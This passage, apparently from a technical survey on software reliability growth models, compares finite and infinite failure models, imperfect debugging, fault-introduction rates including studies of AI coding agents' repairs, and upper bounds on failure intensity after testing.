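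finite: μ(t) = aF(t)

infinite: μ(t) = −ln(1 − F(t))

The finite and infinite versions share the distribution F, but their curves can have very different shapes. As t grows, F(t) approaches one, so the finite version approaches a, while the logarithm in the infinite version grows without limit. If F is a Pareto distribution, the infinite version is Musa and Okumoto's model. If F is exponential, the finite version is Goel and Okumoto's model, and the infinite version is a straight line, which means no reliability growth.

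The data were 16 well-known records with between 9 and 136 faults each. Eight give the processor time of every failure, and eight give only the number of faults found each week. For each record, Li and colleagues compared the best finite version with the best infinite one in several ways:

- Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the curve and the observed count.
- The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted constants and L is the maximum likelihood. Lower is better. The first term penalises a model for extra constants, which would improve its fit even if they described nothing real.
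- Prediction error is the mean squared error over the rest of the record when the analyst fits the model to only the first 20, 50 or 80 percent of it.

The table counts the records on which the infinite version did better:

| Measure | Processor-time records (of 8) | Weekly records (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in fit | 0 | 0 |
| AIC | 5 | 3 |
| Prediction from 20% of the test | 3 | 7 |
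| Prediction from 50% of the test | 4 | 3 |
| Prediction from 80% of the test | 3 | 1 |

According to the paper's text, the infinite versions have the lower AIC in three comparisons on the processor-time records, but its table shows five. The difference hardly matters, because the margins are between 0.8 and 1.6 units. A gap of d units corresponds to a relative likelihood of e^(d/2), so even the widest margin favours the infinite version by only about two to one. In four of the five cases, the finite version made the data slightly more probable and had the higher AIC only because its one extra constant added two units.

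The finite versions had the lower mean squared error in every comparison, but this result is no more decisive, since most of them have that extra constant and the measure does not penalize it.

On the weekly records, the finite versions had the lower AIC five times, by 5 to 31 units. This could mean that the faults were running out, but one project suggests another explanation. A command and control system with 54 faults was recorded in both processor time and weeks. The infinite version had the lower AIC by 1.4 units in processor time, while the finite version had the lower AIC by 12 in weeks. The program had the same faults in both cases, so their number cannot explain the reversal. The amount of testing per week probably varied, and a model that can follow those variations will fit the weekly counts better.

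### Why the infinite versions did well early

The infinite versions gave better forecasts on seven of the eight weekly records when only 20 percent of the test was over. Li and colleagues conclude that infinite models are especially useful early in testing, but the prediction errors differ by less than 1 percent in two of the seven cases. One of these records has only nine faults in 14 weeks, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from its first 20 percent.

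In two other cases, both on printer software, a model by Cox and Lewis won. Its failure intensity is an exponential function of time. If that intensity falls, μ(t) levels off and the curve is the same as Goel and Okumoto's. Goel and Okumoto's model was among the finite candidates, so a curve with falling intensity could not have beaten the best of them. The winning curve must therefore have had a rising intensity. Weekly counts often rise at first as testers learn the system and increase their effort. These two results show that forecasting an early levelling off during that phase is a mistake, but they are not evidence that the stock of faults is inexhaustible.

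The same overlap makes the label "infinite" unreliable elsewhere in the comparison. On three of the 16 records, the Cox–Lewis model was the best of the infinite versions by AIC, but the fitted model forecast fewer failures in a second period of equal length than in the first. Its intensity was therefore falling, so its curve had a limit even though the model was classed as infinite. On one set of Tandem data with 120 faults, the limit works out at about 212.

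Both families also produced some very poor forecasts. On a record of 73 failures, the best finite version at the 20 percent mark was typically wrong by about 96 failures, compared with 22 for the best infinite one. On a record of 136 failures, the best infinite version at the 80 percent mark was wrong by about 29, compared with 3 for the best finite one. Li and colleagues chose the best of 11 candidates in each family after seeing the outcome. A manager cannot do that during a test, so the results show how well each family could have done with a perfect choice of model.

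Li and colleagues also calculated the probability that each program would run without failure for as long again as its test had lasted. The finite versions gave the higher probability on 14 of the 16 records. For one of the printer programs, with 58 faults found in 33 weeks, the finite version gave a 96 percent chance of no failure in the next 33 weeks. The infinite version's probability implies about 62 failures in those weeks, more than in the whole test. Li and colleagues regard the infinite versions as safely conservative. In this case, however, the infinite version also fitted the record far worse, by 15 units of AIC, so its low probability came from a poor description of the data.

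### Industrial and open-source records

Ullah, Morisio and Vetro' (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, used more datasets and fewer models. Of their 50 datasets, 22 came from system tests of industrial software, 10 from industrial software in use, and 18 from open-source projects. They compared Musa and Okumoto's model with seven finite-failure models, including several with S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off.

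They fitted each model to the first two thirds of a dataset and predicted the final count. The table shows how often a model both fitted well and came within 10 percent of that count:

| Model | Category | Industrial datasets (of 32) | Open-source datasets (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa and Okumoto | Infinite | 17 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | Finite | 14 | 7 |
| Goel and Okumoto | Finite | 9 | 6 |
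| Gompertz | Finite | 5 | 8 |

Musa and Okumoto's infinite-failure model and Goel and Okumoto's finite-failure model each have two constants, so comparing them is fair. The infinite-failure model succeeded almost twice as often as the finite-failure model on industrial data, but it nearly always failed on open-source data, usually by predicting too many faults.

We cannot safely conclude that open-source programs have a limited stock of faults and industrial ones do not. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users of an open-source release are slow to start reporting faults, which would favour S-shaped curves. They also warn that the open-source data do not separate testing from use. The result may also arise because 12 of the 18 datasets cover successive releases of two Apache projects. When a new release appears, people stop using the old one and reporting its faults, however many remain.

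The 10 percent criterion is also lenient. If testers have found 85 of an eventual 100 faults, a model that predicts 92 in total passes, even though it misses 8 of the 15 remaining faults.

### Judging a model by its past forecasts

No model performs best in all of these comparisons. Peter Keiller and Miller reached a similar result in 1991 with 20 datasets, six ordinary models and eight rules for switching between models during a test. They could make no strong recommendation, but they found many of the models useful for programs that need only ordinary reliability.

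Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, had already proposed giving up the search for a model that is best in general and instead finding out which model suits a particular program by checking forecasts during testing. After each failure, the analyst refits every model to the data so far and records its probability distribution for the time to the next failure. When that failure occurs, the analyst compares the actual time with each distribution. Each forecast is therefore tested against data that was not used to make it.

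The u-plot is one tool for this. If a model's distribution for the next wait is F and the actual wait is t, then u = F(t) is the probability the model gave to a wait of t or less. Suppose the model predicts an exponential wait with a mean of ten hours, and the failure comes after two. Then u = 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18. If the forecasts are right, the values of u spread evenly between zero and one over many failures. Too many low values mean failures keep coming sooner than predicted, so the model is too optimistic.

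A u-plot checks one model at a time. To compare two, the analyst multiplies together the probability densities that each model gave to the actual waits, then takes the ratio of the two products, called the prequential likelihood ratio. This ratio can change quickly once the two curves have separated. If the finite and logarithmic curves from the 100-fault example were both still plausible at hour 500, a failure ten hours later would favour the logarithmic curve by a factor of about six. Fifty hours without a failure would favour the finite curve by a factor of about 370, because the logarithmic curve predicts six failures in that time.

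As Ullah and colleagues report, the 1986 study applied five evaluation methods to ten models and found that the best model depended on the method. Miller stresses that each evaluation tests a whole prediction system, which includes the estimation method as well as the model. A poor score for Goel and Okumoto's model therefore doesn't show whether it forecast badly because its curve is wrong or because maximum likelihood produced an infinite estimate of the number of faults from a short record.

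### Correcting a model's habitual error

If a model's past forecasts have been wrong in a consistent way, an analyst can use those errors to correct its next forecast. Keiller and Littlewood introduced this method in 1984, and Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell developed it in 1990 under the name "recalibration".

The correction comes from the u-plot. Suppose a model gives an 18 percent chance of a failure in the next two hours, but 40 percent of its past values of u were at or below 0.18. The analyst replaces the 18 percent with 40 percent, and corrects the probability for every other length of time in the same way. According to Miller, the corrected forecasts tend to be at least as good as the originals and are often significantly better.

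Recalibration makes the choice of family less important for predicting the next failure. An over-optimistic finite model and a pessimistic infinite one can end up with similar forecasts, because recalibration corrects them in opposite directions. It helps less with distant forecasts, because the correction relies on the model's errors staying the same, and the errors of a curve that levels off too soon grow as the test continues.

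### What a good forecast says about the number of faults

A model can forecast accurately even if its assumption about the number of faults is false. The 838-fault program from Miller's gamma family is an example. After 1,000 hours, its failure record is typically only about 1.5 times as likely under the true curve as under the logarithmic one, so an analyst could forecast well with the logarithmic model throughout the test.

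A better result for a finite model is equally ambiguous. Failures may level off because programmers have removed most of the faults, because testers have slowed down, or because users have moved to a newer release. Recording failures in execution time rules out some of these explanations, but it can't reveal faults too rare to have caused a failure during the test.

Accurate forecasts are therefore evidence about the shape of μ(t) over the forecast period, under the conditions in which the data were collected. If a model has forecast the last few weeks well, a manager can reasonably use it to forecast the next few. But this accuracy is no reason to trust the model's estimate of the total number of faults, or its assumption that there is no finite total.

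## Repairs that leave or add faults

In the models so far, every repair removes one fault and adds none. Real repairs can fail to remove a fault or can introduce a new one, and both are called imperfect debugging. Suppose a programmer adds the missing check to the payroll program but tests the wrong field. The fault is still there, so the crash will come back. If the check is correct but skips the employee altogether, the crash is gone, but somebody on paid leave now receives no wage. A failed removal delays the decline in the number of faults, and a new fault increases that number. If repairs add enough faults, the expected number of failures can grow without limit, even though the program never contains infinitely many faults at once.

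### Repairs that leave the fault in place

Let p be the probability that a repair removes the fault. If the repair fails, the fault keeps its failure rate φ and eventually causes another failure. The number of failures from one fault then follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, so a program with N faults is expected to fail N/p times in total. With 100 faults, that is about 111 failures if p is 0.9 and 200 if p is 0.5.

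The curve follows from the same reasoning. Each fault causes failures at rate φ, and a fraction p of them lead to its removal, so faults disappear at rate pφ. This gives

λ(t) = Nφe^(−pφt)

μ(t) = (N/p)(1 − e^(−pφt))

Failed repairs therefore raise the limit on the expected number of failures and slow the approach to it, but the limit is still finite. With φ = 0.01 per hour and p = 0.5, the failure intensity halves every 139 hours instead of every 69.

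Yamada, in *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career*, gives typing errors and misread test results as reasons for failed repairs. He builds them into Moranda's geometric model, in which each successful repair multiplies the failure rate by k. A successful repair therefore multiplies the mean wait for the next failure by 1/k, and a failed one leaves it unchanged. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

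mean wait for the n-th failure = (1/D)(p/k + 1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

where D is the initial failure rate. With D = 1 per hour and k = e^(−0.0135), 100 perfect repairs lengthen the mean wait from 1 hour to 3.9. If p is 0.9, 100 attempts lengthen it to 3.4. The expected number of failures has no limit in either case.

### Repairs that add faults

Now suppose that every repair removes its fault but adds r new ones on average, each with the same rate φ. Let x(t) be the expected number of faults in the program at time t, starting at a. Failures occur at rate φx, and each repair changes the number of faults by r − 1 on average, so

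dx/dt = −φ(1 − r)x

The solution is x(t) = ae^(−φ(1−r)t). The failure intensity is φx(t), and integrating it gives

μ(t) = a/(1 − r) · (1 − e^(−φ(1−r)t))

This form is associated with Ohba and Chou's *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?* (1989). Counting generations of faults gives the same limit. Repairing the original a faults adds ar new ones, repairing those adds ar², and so on. If r is below one, the total is a/(1 − r). The calculation doesn't use φ, so the total is the same even if the faults have unequal rates.

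With a = 100 and φ = 0.01 per hour, the formula gives:

| r | Failures by hour 100 | Failures by hour 500 | Failures by hour 1,000 | Intensity at hour 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 99 | 100 | 0.0067 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 66 | 110 | 111 | 0.011 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 184 | 199 | 0.082 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 393 | 632 | 0.61 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 105 | 649 | 1,718 | 1.65 | no limit |

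A small r does little harm. At r = 0.1, the program has 11 extra failures in total and takes 333 hours instead of 300 to reach an intensity of 0.05 failures an hour. The harm grows quickly as r approaches one. At r = 1, each repair replaces one fault with another on average, so failures continue at one an hour indefinitely. Above one, making repairs is worse than leaving the faults alone. At r = 1.1, the intensity doubles every 693 hours.

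The threshold applies to averages, and a single program can behave differently. If every repair adds exactly one fault, the program always has 100 faults. But r is also one if half of all repairs add no fault and the other half add two. The number of faults then rises and falls at random until it reaches zero, which eventually happens in every program. About half of such programs would be free of faults after 3.3 years of continuous execution. The average failure rate across all of them would still be one an hour, because faults would have multiplied in the remaining programs. So μ(t) can grow without limit even though every program eventually stops failing.

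If repairs can both fail and add faults, each attempt removes p − r faults on average. The formula then uses p − r in place of 1 − r, and the threshold becomes r = p. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the expected total is 143 failures. In Musa's basic model, p − r is the factor that gives the number of faults removed per failure.

### Faults that arrive with time

A program can also gain faults when people add features to it, whether or not they repair anything. Shigeru Yamada, Koichi Tokuno and Shunji Osaki modelled this by letting the total number of faults grow with time. If a(t) is the expected number that the program has ever contained, Goel and Okumoto's equation becomes

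dμ/dt = φ(a(t) − μ)

Suppose the total grows by c faults an hour, so that a(t) = a + ct. The number of undiscovered faults then rises by c an hour through new arrivals and falls by φ times its current size through repair. The two balance when c/φ faults are present, and the failure intensity is

λ(t) = c + (aφ − c)e^(−φt)

The intensity settles at c, the rate at which people add faults, instead of zero. If they add one fault every 20 hours to the example program, c is 0.05, and the program settles at about five undiscovered faults and one failure every 20 hours. Further testing can't reduce the intensity to 0.01 an hour while people keep adding faults at that pace. Hoang Pham, L. Nordmann and X. Zhang combined a linearly growing total number of faults with a per-fault rate that rises as testers learn the system. The rising rate speeds up discovery, but it can't bring the long-run intensity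 below the rate at which people add faults.

Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki also considered exponential growth, a(t) = ae^(αt), in which even a small α eventually reverses the improvement. With a = 100, φ = 0.01 and α = 0.0001 per hour, the intensity falls to about 0.011 at hour 912 and then rises, in the long run doubling about every 6,900 hours.

In another version, Yamada adds a constant θ (not the θ of the logarithmic model) to the falling failure rate of the original faults, to represent failures from faults that repairs have introduced. This is a questionable description of repair, because those failures occur at their full rate from the start, before anyone has repaired anything. They also continue at that rate when failures, and therefore repairs, have become rare. A constant arrival rate is easier to defend for a program under steady development, where new features keep coming however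 few failures there are.

### Minimal repair and record values

A minimal repair returns a system to service with the same failure rate it had just before the failure. The idea comes from hardware. Replacing a broken fan belt gets a car running again but leaves the rest of the car as worn as before.

Let F(t) be the probability that a system has had its first failure by time t. A fraction 1 − F(t) of such systems are still running at time t, and they fail at the rate F′(t)/(1 − F(t)), where F′ is the derivative of F. A minimal repair leaves this rate unchanged, so it is the failure intensity at time t however many repairs there have been:

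λ(t) = F′(t)/(1 − F(t))

This is the derivative of −ln(1 − F(t)), and F(0) is zero, so

μ(t) = −ln(1 − F(t))

This is the formula for the infinite versions in the comparison of 11 pairs of models. For the Pareto distribution, 1 − F(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α), and therefore

μ(t) = α ln(1 + t/β)

This is Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model with α = 1/θ and β = 1/(λ₀θ). For λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135, α is 74 and β is 74 hours.

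Lynn Kuo and Tae Young Yang described the same process in terms of records. They divided the Poisson models into general order statistics models and record value models, as Li (2023) recounts in *A Study on Markov Process Modeling for Software Reliability Assessment*. Suppose someone draws waiting times of 5, 3, 9, 2 and 14 hours from F. Sorting them gives failures at hours 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14, as in a finite model. Keeping only the values that exceed all earlier ones gives failures at hours 5, 9 and 14. After a record at hour 9, the next is a draw from F that exceeds 9, which is also how the next failure time arises under minimal repair. An endless series of draws keeps producing records, although they become rarer.

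*Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* justifies its infinite versions by minimal repair, arguing that a finite total number of failures is too strong an assumption when debugging is imperfect. But minimal repair leaves the failure rate as it was just before the failure, so it doesn't explain why reliability grows. If programmers only restart the payroll program after each crash, its failure rate stays constant. In the Pareto case, the failure intensity falls over time, but the repairs don't cause the decrease.

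A Pareto distribution could instead come from not knowing a program's constant failure rate, since a long run without failure suggests that the rate is low. A failure should then raise the estimate of the rate, but minimal repair requires the rate to stay the same. For software, minimal repair is therefore better treated as a way to construct curves than as a description of what programmers do.

### How often people's repairs go wrong

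The proportional model depends on r, and several studies give a rough idea of its size. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled repairs of faults found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39 percent for concurrency faults, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Developers who had never worked on the files concerned made 27 percent of the incorrect repairs.

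The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) gives a lower figure for new faults alone. It quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that about 7 percent of repairs contain a new fault. In very complex and badly structured programs, the share has exceeded 20 percent.

In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced 1,579 regressions, which are faults that stop a working feature from working, to the changes that introduced and repaired them. Of 1,542 repairing changes, 60 (3.9 percent) also introduced another recorded regression. In one case, a repair for a crash in a graphics driver made the driver get the size of a memory table wrong on an older chipset, and the repair for that introduced a third fault. The sequence took 290 days to resolve.

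Of the 100 such sequences that Xiao and colleagues found, 95 contained two faults and five contained three. If 4 percent of repairs introduce a fault, about four in 100 sequences should reach a third, so the data give little sign that fixing a faulty repair is much riskier than any other repair. But the sequences overlap, and the study could count only introduced faults that somebody had reported and traced to a repair. Because of this undercounting, the true r is probably higher than 0.039.

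The table shows how many failures a program with 100 faults would have in total at these rates:

| Source | Share of repairs that go wrong | Total expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, recorded regressions | 3.9% | 104 |
| Jones, typical programs | 7% | 108 |
| Yin and colleagues, lower figure | 14.8% | 117 |
| Yin and colleagues, upper figure | 24.4% | 132 |
| Yin and colleagues, concurrency faults | 39% | 164 |

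The formula for the total depends only on p − r, so it doesn't matter whether a faulty repair leaves the old fault or adds a new one. A repair that does both counts twice. Even so, these rates are far below the threshold, so faulty repairs alone seem unlikely to give ordinary software an unlimited expected number of failures.

New faults can make late repairs unwise even when each repair adds fewer than one fault on average. Suppose programmers repair a payroll fault that causes one failure every 5,000 hours, and the repair has a 7 percent chance of adding a fault that causes one every 100 hours. The repair removes 0.0002 failures an hour and adds 0.0007 on average. A repair that replaces a common fault with two extremely rare ones greatly improves the program for years, although r, the average number of faults added per repair, is 2. The threshold r = 1 determines whether the total number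 of failures is finite, but the near-term failure rate depends on how often the new faults cause failures.

### Repairs by AI coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that edit code and run tests with little supervision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested four agents on faults whose repair requires changes in several places. Two of them, Qwen Code and Gemini CLI, increased the number of failing tests by an average of 1.5 and 2.1 per attempt. These increases don't mean that r was above one, because a single new fault can make many tests fail, and a team that ran the tests would have rejected many of those attempts.

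*TDAD* (2026) suggests that such filtering could work well. In its experiments, every patch that broke a previously passing test also failed to resolve the reported problem, so rejecting those patches would not have discarded any successful repairs. But only about 30 percent of attempts succeeded in the first round of experiments, and the tests could detect damage only in the behavior they covered.

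The most direct evidence on p comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They gave ten agents 280 series of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects, and checked the work with hidden tests. When agents learned only that their work had failed and had one chance to repair it, they corrected between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. Naming the failing test raised this to between a quarter and a half. These values of p are low partly because the agents were told less about each failure than a programmer usually knows.

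With one extra repair attempt after every failed request, the share of series that ended with all tests passing rose from 51 to 59 percent on average, but the share in which a previously passing test broke at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points. This increase isn't an estimate of r, because one series can contain several repairs. Even without the extra attempts, a later request broke a passing test in 23 to 43 percent of series. If the risk was the same at every request, about 1 to 3 percent of requests broke a passing test. Those requests covered changes in general, so this figure is closer to the rate at which development adds faults than to r.

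Comparisons of coding agents with people also mostly cover changes in general, and their results disagree. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) compared agents' and people's changes that popular open-source projects accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of the agents' changes needed a verified follow-up repair, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes introduced faults slightly less often than people's, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

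*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) also reports a result that favours the agents. For each human repair, it examined the previous change to the same file. Three agents had made that change only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share of all changes would predict. However, this measure leaves out repairs by agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people made only 27 percent of the follow-up repairs to agents' changes, compared with 89 percent of those to people's changes. If those shares applied here, an agent that introduced faults as often as people would have a ratio of about 0.3, so the low ratios are weak evidence that agents introduce fewer faults.

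### Why failure times cannot reveal r

Estimating r from a program's own failure record would avoid these differences between studies, but the proportional model rules it out. Its curve is Goel and Okumoto's with a/(1 − r) in place of a and φ(1 − r) in place of φ. An analyst who fits the curve learns only those two combinations, which fit equally well with any r below one. For example, these three programs have the same μ(t) at every time:

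| r | Faults at the start | φ per hour | Total expected failures | Expected faults left at hour 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.005 | 200 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 0.0056 | 200 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 200 | 37 |

All three have 74 expected failures still to come at hour 200, so a manager who only wants to forecast failures doesn't need r. But the number of faults left could be half what the perfect-repair model gives. Karanta notes that the total number of faults is usually meaningful only if maintenance adds none.

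Failed removals and added faults can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose that in one program 10 percent of repairs leave the fault in place, and in another 10 percent replace it with a new fault of the same rate. In both programs, the number of faults after each failure stays the same with probability 0.1 and drops by one with probability 0.9. If the programs start with the same number of faults, any sequence of failure times is as probable in one as in the other, so they couldn't be told apart by failure times alone, even with thousands of repeated tests.

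The difficulty increases if r can change during a test. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults of equal rate, and repairs become riskier as it ages, so that r is 0.5 when 50 faults remain and 0.9 when 10 remain. In general, r = 1 − x/100. Ignoring random variation, the number of faults then follows

dx/dt = −φx²/100

which gives x(t) = 100/(1 + φt). With φ = 0.01 per hour, the failure intensity is 1/(1 + 0.01t), exactly as in Musa and Okumoto's model with λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.01. The expected number of failures grows without limit while the number of faults falls towards zero. An analyst who sees a logarithmic curve therefore can't tell from its shape whether the faults had unequal rates or the repairs got worse.

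Better records can separate these explanations. If testers identify the fault behind each failure, they can estimate p from the failures that recur after a repair. They can estimate r by using the project's version history to check whether a repair introduced the faulty code. But a new fault goes undetected until it causes a failure, so the records understate how often recent repairs add faults. If φ is 0.01 per hour, a fault added 50 hours before the end of a test has a 39 percent chance of causing a failure before the test ends.

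## How fast the failure rate can fall

Managers often test towards a target failure intensity, such as one failure in 10,000 hours. The finite and logarithmic models from the earlier examples differ by a factor of 800 in how much testing this target requires, mostly because they make different assumptions about the failure rate of each fault. An analyst who doesn't trust any such assumption can still calculate an upper limit on the failure intensity using only the number of faults.

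### A limit for faults of any rate

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield assume perfect repair, a constant operational profile, and faults whose rates don't change when other faults are repaired. Under these assumptions, a fault with rate φ remains in the program at time t with probability e^(−φt), so it contributes φe^(−φt) to the expected failure intensity.

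A fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone by time t, and a fault with a very low rate causes few failures even if it is still there. The largest contribution comes from a rate in between. The derivative of φe^(−φt) with respect to φ is (1 − φt)e^(−φt), which is zero when φ = 1/t. The contribution at that rate is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more, so for N faults

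λ(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

After 1,000 hours, for example, a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 hours contributes 0.00037 failures an hour. A fault with ten times that rate contributes less than 0.000001, and one with a tenth of that rate contributes 0.00009.

The intensity equals the limit only if every fault has rate 1/t, which can happen at only one moment in a test. At other times the limit is higher than the true intensity, but often not by much. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five tenfold bands, the limit is about four times the true intensity.

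The analyst still needs a value for N, and failure times give poor estimates of it. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating N independently, for example from the number of lines of code. Doubling the estimate doubles the required testing time, but a wrong assumption about the rates can cause a much larger error.

### Testing time for one target

The table shows how much testing reduces the intensity to 0.0001 failures an hour, using the limit and several examples from earlier sections:

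| Program | Number of faults | Hours of testing | Years of continuous execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 0.01 per hour | 100 | 921 | 0.1 |
| Gamma family, α = 1 | 172 | 17,000 | 2 |
| Rates spread over eight tenfold bands | 160 | 87,000 | 10 |
| Gamma family, α = 0.1 | 838 | 363,000 | 41 |
| Unknown rates, using the limit N/(e·t) | 100 | 368,000 | 42 |
| Logarithmic model, λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135 | no limit | 741,000 | 85 |

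The spread of the rates affects testing time more here than whether the number of faults is finite. With 100 faults, replacing equal rates of 0.01 with unknown rates multiplies the testing time by 400. Switching from that model to the logarithmic model, which assumes infinitely many faults, only doubles it. If the eight bands continued forever, the program would have infinitely many faults, but testing would still take about 87,000 hours.

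The limit is a worst case, and the program that reaches it is unusual. Each of its 100 faults causes one failure in 368,000 hours (42 years), so the program starts at 0.00027 failures an hour, and that much testing barely improves it. Measuring the initial failure rate alone hardly lowers the worst case. If the program starts at one failure an hour, a single fault could be causing nearly all the failures while the other 99 rarely cause any, and the worst case is still 364,000 hours.

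Assuming a shape for the distribution helps more. Bishop and Bloomfield also calculate the worst case when the rates follow a gamma distribution and the initial failure rate is known. For 100 faults and an initial rate of one failure an hour, this reduces the testing time to about 45,000 hours. They later derived a less pessimistic limit for log-normal rates too.

The original limit has been compared with several failure records. One came from an experiment with three versions of the same program, which contained 31 distinct faults. Most times to failure were longer than the limit implied, and the only one that was much shorter came from a fault introduced by a repair. In another record, a telephone switch improved from about one failure a day to about one a year, and the gamma version forecast this improvement to within a factor of three. However, the forecast set N at 1.5 times the number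 of known faults, a figure that a manager would not have had at release.

A widely used program can accumulate hundreds of thousands of hours of operation, since a thousand copies running continuously reach 368,000 hours in about 15 days.

### Why intensity often falls as 1/t

The limit is only an upper bound, but Brady, Anderson and Ball argue in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (1999) that the actual failure intensity of a large program falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant.

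The first half of their argument gives another upper bound. Let x(t) be the expected number of faults left at time t. Under perfect repair, x falls at rate λ, while tλ changes at rate λ + t·dλ/dt. Their sum, x + tλ, therefore changes at rate t·dλ/dt, which is negative while the intensity is falling. The sum never exceeds its starting value, N, and x can't be negative, so λ is at most N/t. This bound is weaker than Bishop and Bloomfield's by a factor of e, but it doesn't require each fault to have a constant rate.

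Brady and colleagues argue that tλ stays nearly constant when there have been many more tests than faults but far fewer than possible inputs. They reason that any part of tλ that shrinks quickly soon becomes negligible, while any part that shrinks very slowly is nearly constant.

This step doesn't follow for every program, because it needs a wide spread of fault rates. If a program has 100 faults, each with a rate of 0.01 per hour, tλ falls from 37 at hour 100 to 3.4 at hour 500 and 0.05 at hour 1,000. Brady and colleagues accept that a small system with few faults improves exponentially instead. If every tenfold band of rates contains 20 faults, tλ stays constant at 20/2.3, or 8.7, until testing reaches the band with the lowest rates.

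They cite Adams's data on IBM software as evidence for such a spread. Under the log-normal distribution that Mullen later fitted to those data, tλ would instead rise and then fall slowly over many tenfold increases in testing time. The 1/t rule is therefore best treated as an approximation for large programs over a limited range.

Where the rule holds, the average gap between failures is about t/k, so reaching an average gap of 10,000 hours takes about 10,000k hours of testing. The rule also implies that rarely used code can cause as many failures as frequently used code. A component that runs once in a thousand tests has had a thousandth of the testing, so its remaining faults are more likely to cause a failure each time it runs, which offsets its lower use.

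### Test time and the gap between failures

Real failure data suggest that k can be large. Miller reports Bev Littlewood's observation that, in the data Musa and Okumoto used for the logarithmic model, the time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total test time, which corresponds to k = 100. Miller adds that the fraction could be below a thousandth at higher reliability. In the logarithmic model, the time between failures approaches θt, so a hundredth corresponds to θ = 0.01.

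Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. The failure intensity therefore fell more slowly than 1/t, as it does in the logarithmic model before θt dominates.

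Bishop and Bloomfield's limit also gives a minimum for the number of faults, N. It must be at least e·t·λ, which is about 190 for the ratio of 70 here. If the estimated mean and the assumptions are right, the program still had at least 60 faults after the 130th repair. This lower limit doesn't depend on the rates being equal.

Littlewood and Strigini attribute the diminishing returns to the faults themselves, not to poor models. They point out that about a third of the faults in Adams's data each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of execution.

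### When use changes

All these results assume a constant operational profile. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, estimates how much the limit rises when the profile changes. He assumes that each fault lies in one block of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that block runs, and that faults are equally likely in every line. He then multiplies the limit by the ratio of each line's new execution rate to its old one, averaged over all lines.

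In a program with a main block followed by two branches, all of equal length, the average is one if testers use both branches equally, even if users later send 99 percent of inputs down one branch. If testers send 99 percent of inputs down one branch and users then split evenly, the limit rises 17-fold, because the less-tested branch runs 50 times as often as in testing.

Bishop found larger effects in a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. When test inputs clustered around the middle of their range and later inputs clustered at the extremes, the limit on the failure rate rose by a factor of 346. When testing covered all input values equally, the same later inputs raised the limit by a factor of 1.2. With the factor of 346, a program with 100 faults would need 127 million hours of testing, instead of 368,000, to guarantee the target failure rate immediately after the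 inputs changed.

Bishop measured the failure rates of 12 known faults in this program under each pattern of inputs. For the changes in pattern that he plotted, the average failure rate stayed below the rescaled limit. If programmers keep repairing faults under the new pattern, the limit eventually returns to N/(e·t). Extra tests of rarely used code make a program less sensitive to changes in use, though Bishop doesn't recommend abandoning realistic tests.

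The same problem arises when testers concentrate on one area. Brady and colleagues calculate that a team testing only a tenth of a uniform program reaches a given failure rate there with a tenth of the tests it would need for the whole program. The team learns little from that rate about the other nine tenths.

### When repairs go wrong

If a repair removes its fault with probability p, the fault's contribution becomes φe^(−pφt), and the limit rises to N/(p·e·t). With p = 0.5, reaching the target takes twice as long as with perfect repair. Bishop and Bloomfield give an equivalent formula for systems where engineers must see several failures before they can identify a fault.

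A repair that adds a fault causes a different problem, because the new fault has had no testing. If the fault arrived at time s, its contribution to the failure rate at time t is at most 1/(e(t − s)), not 1/(e·t). One hour after the repair, that maximum is 0.37 failures an hour, more than 3,000 times the target of 0.0001, however long the rest of the program has run. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that safety engineers can't ignore this risk, since there is no limit on the harm a bad repair can do.

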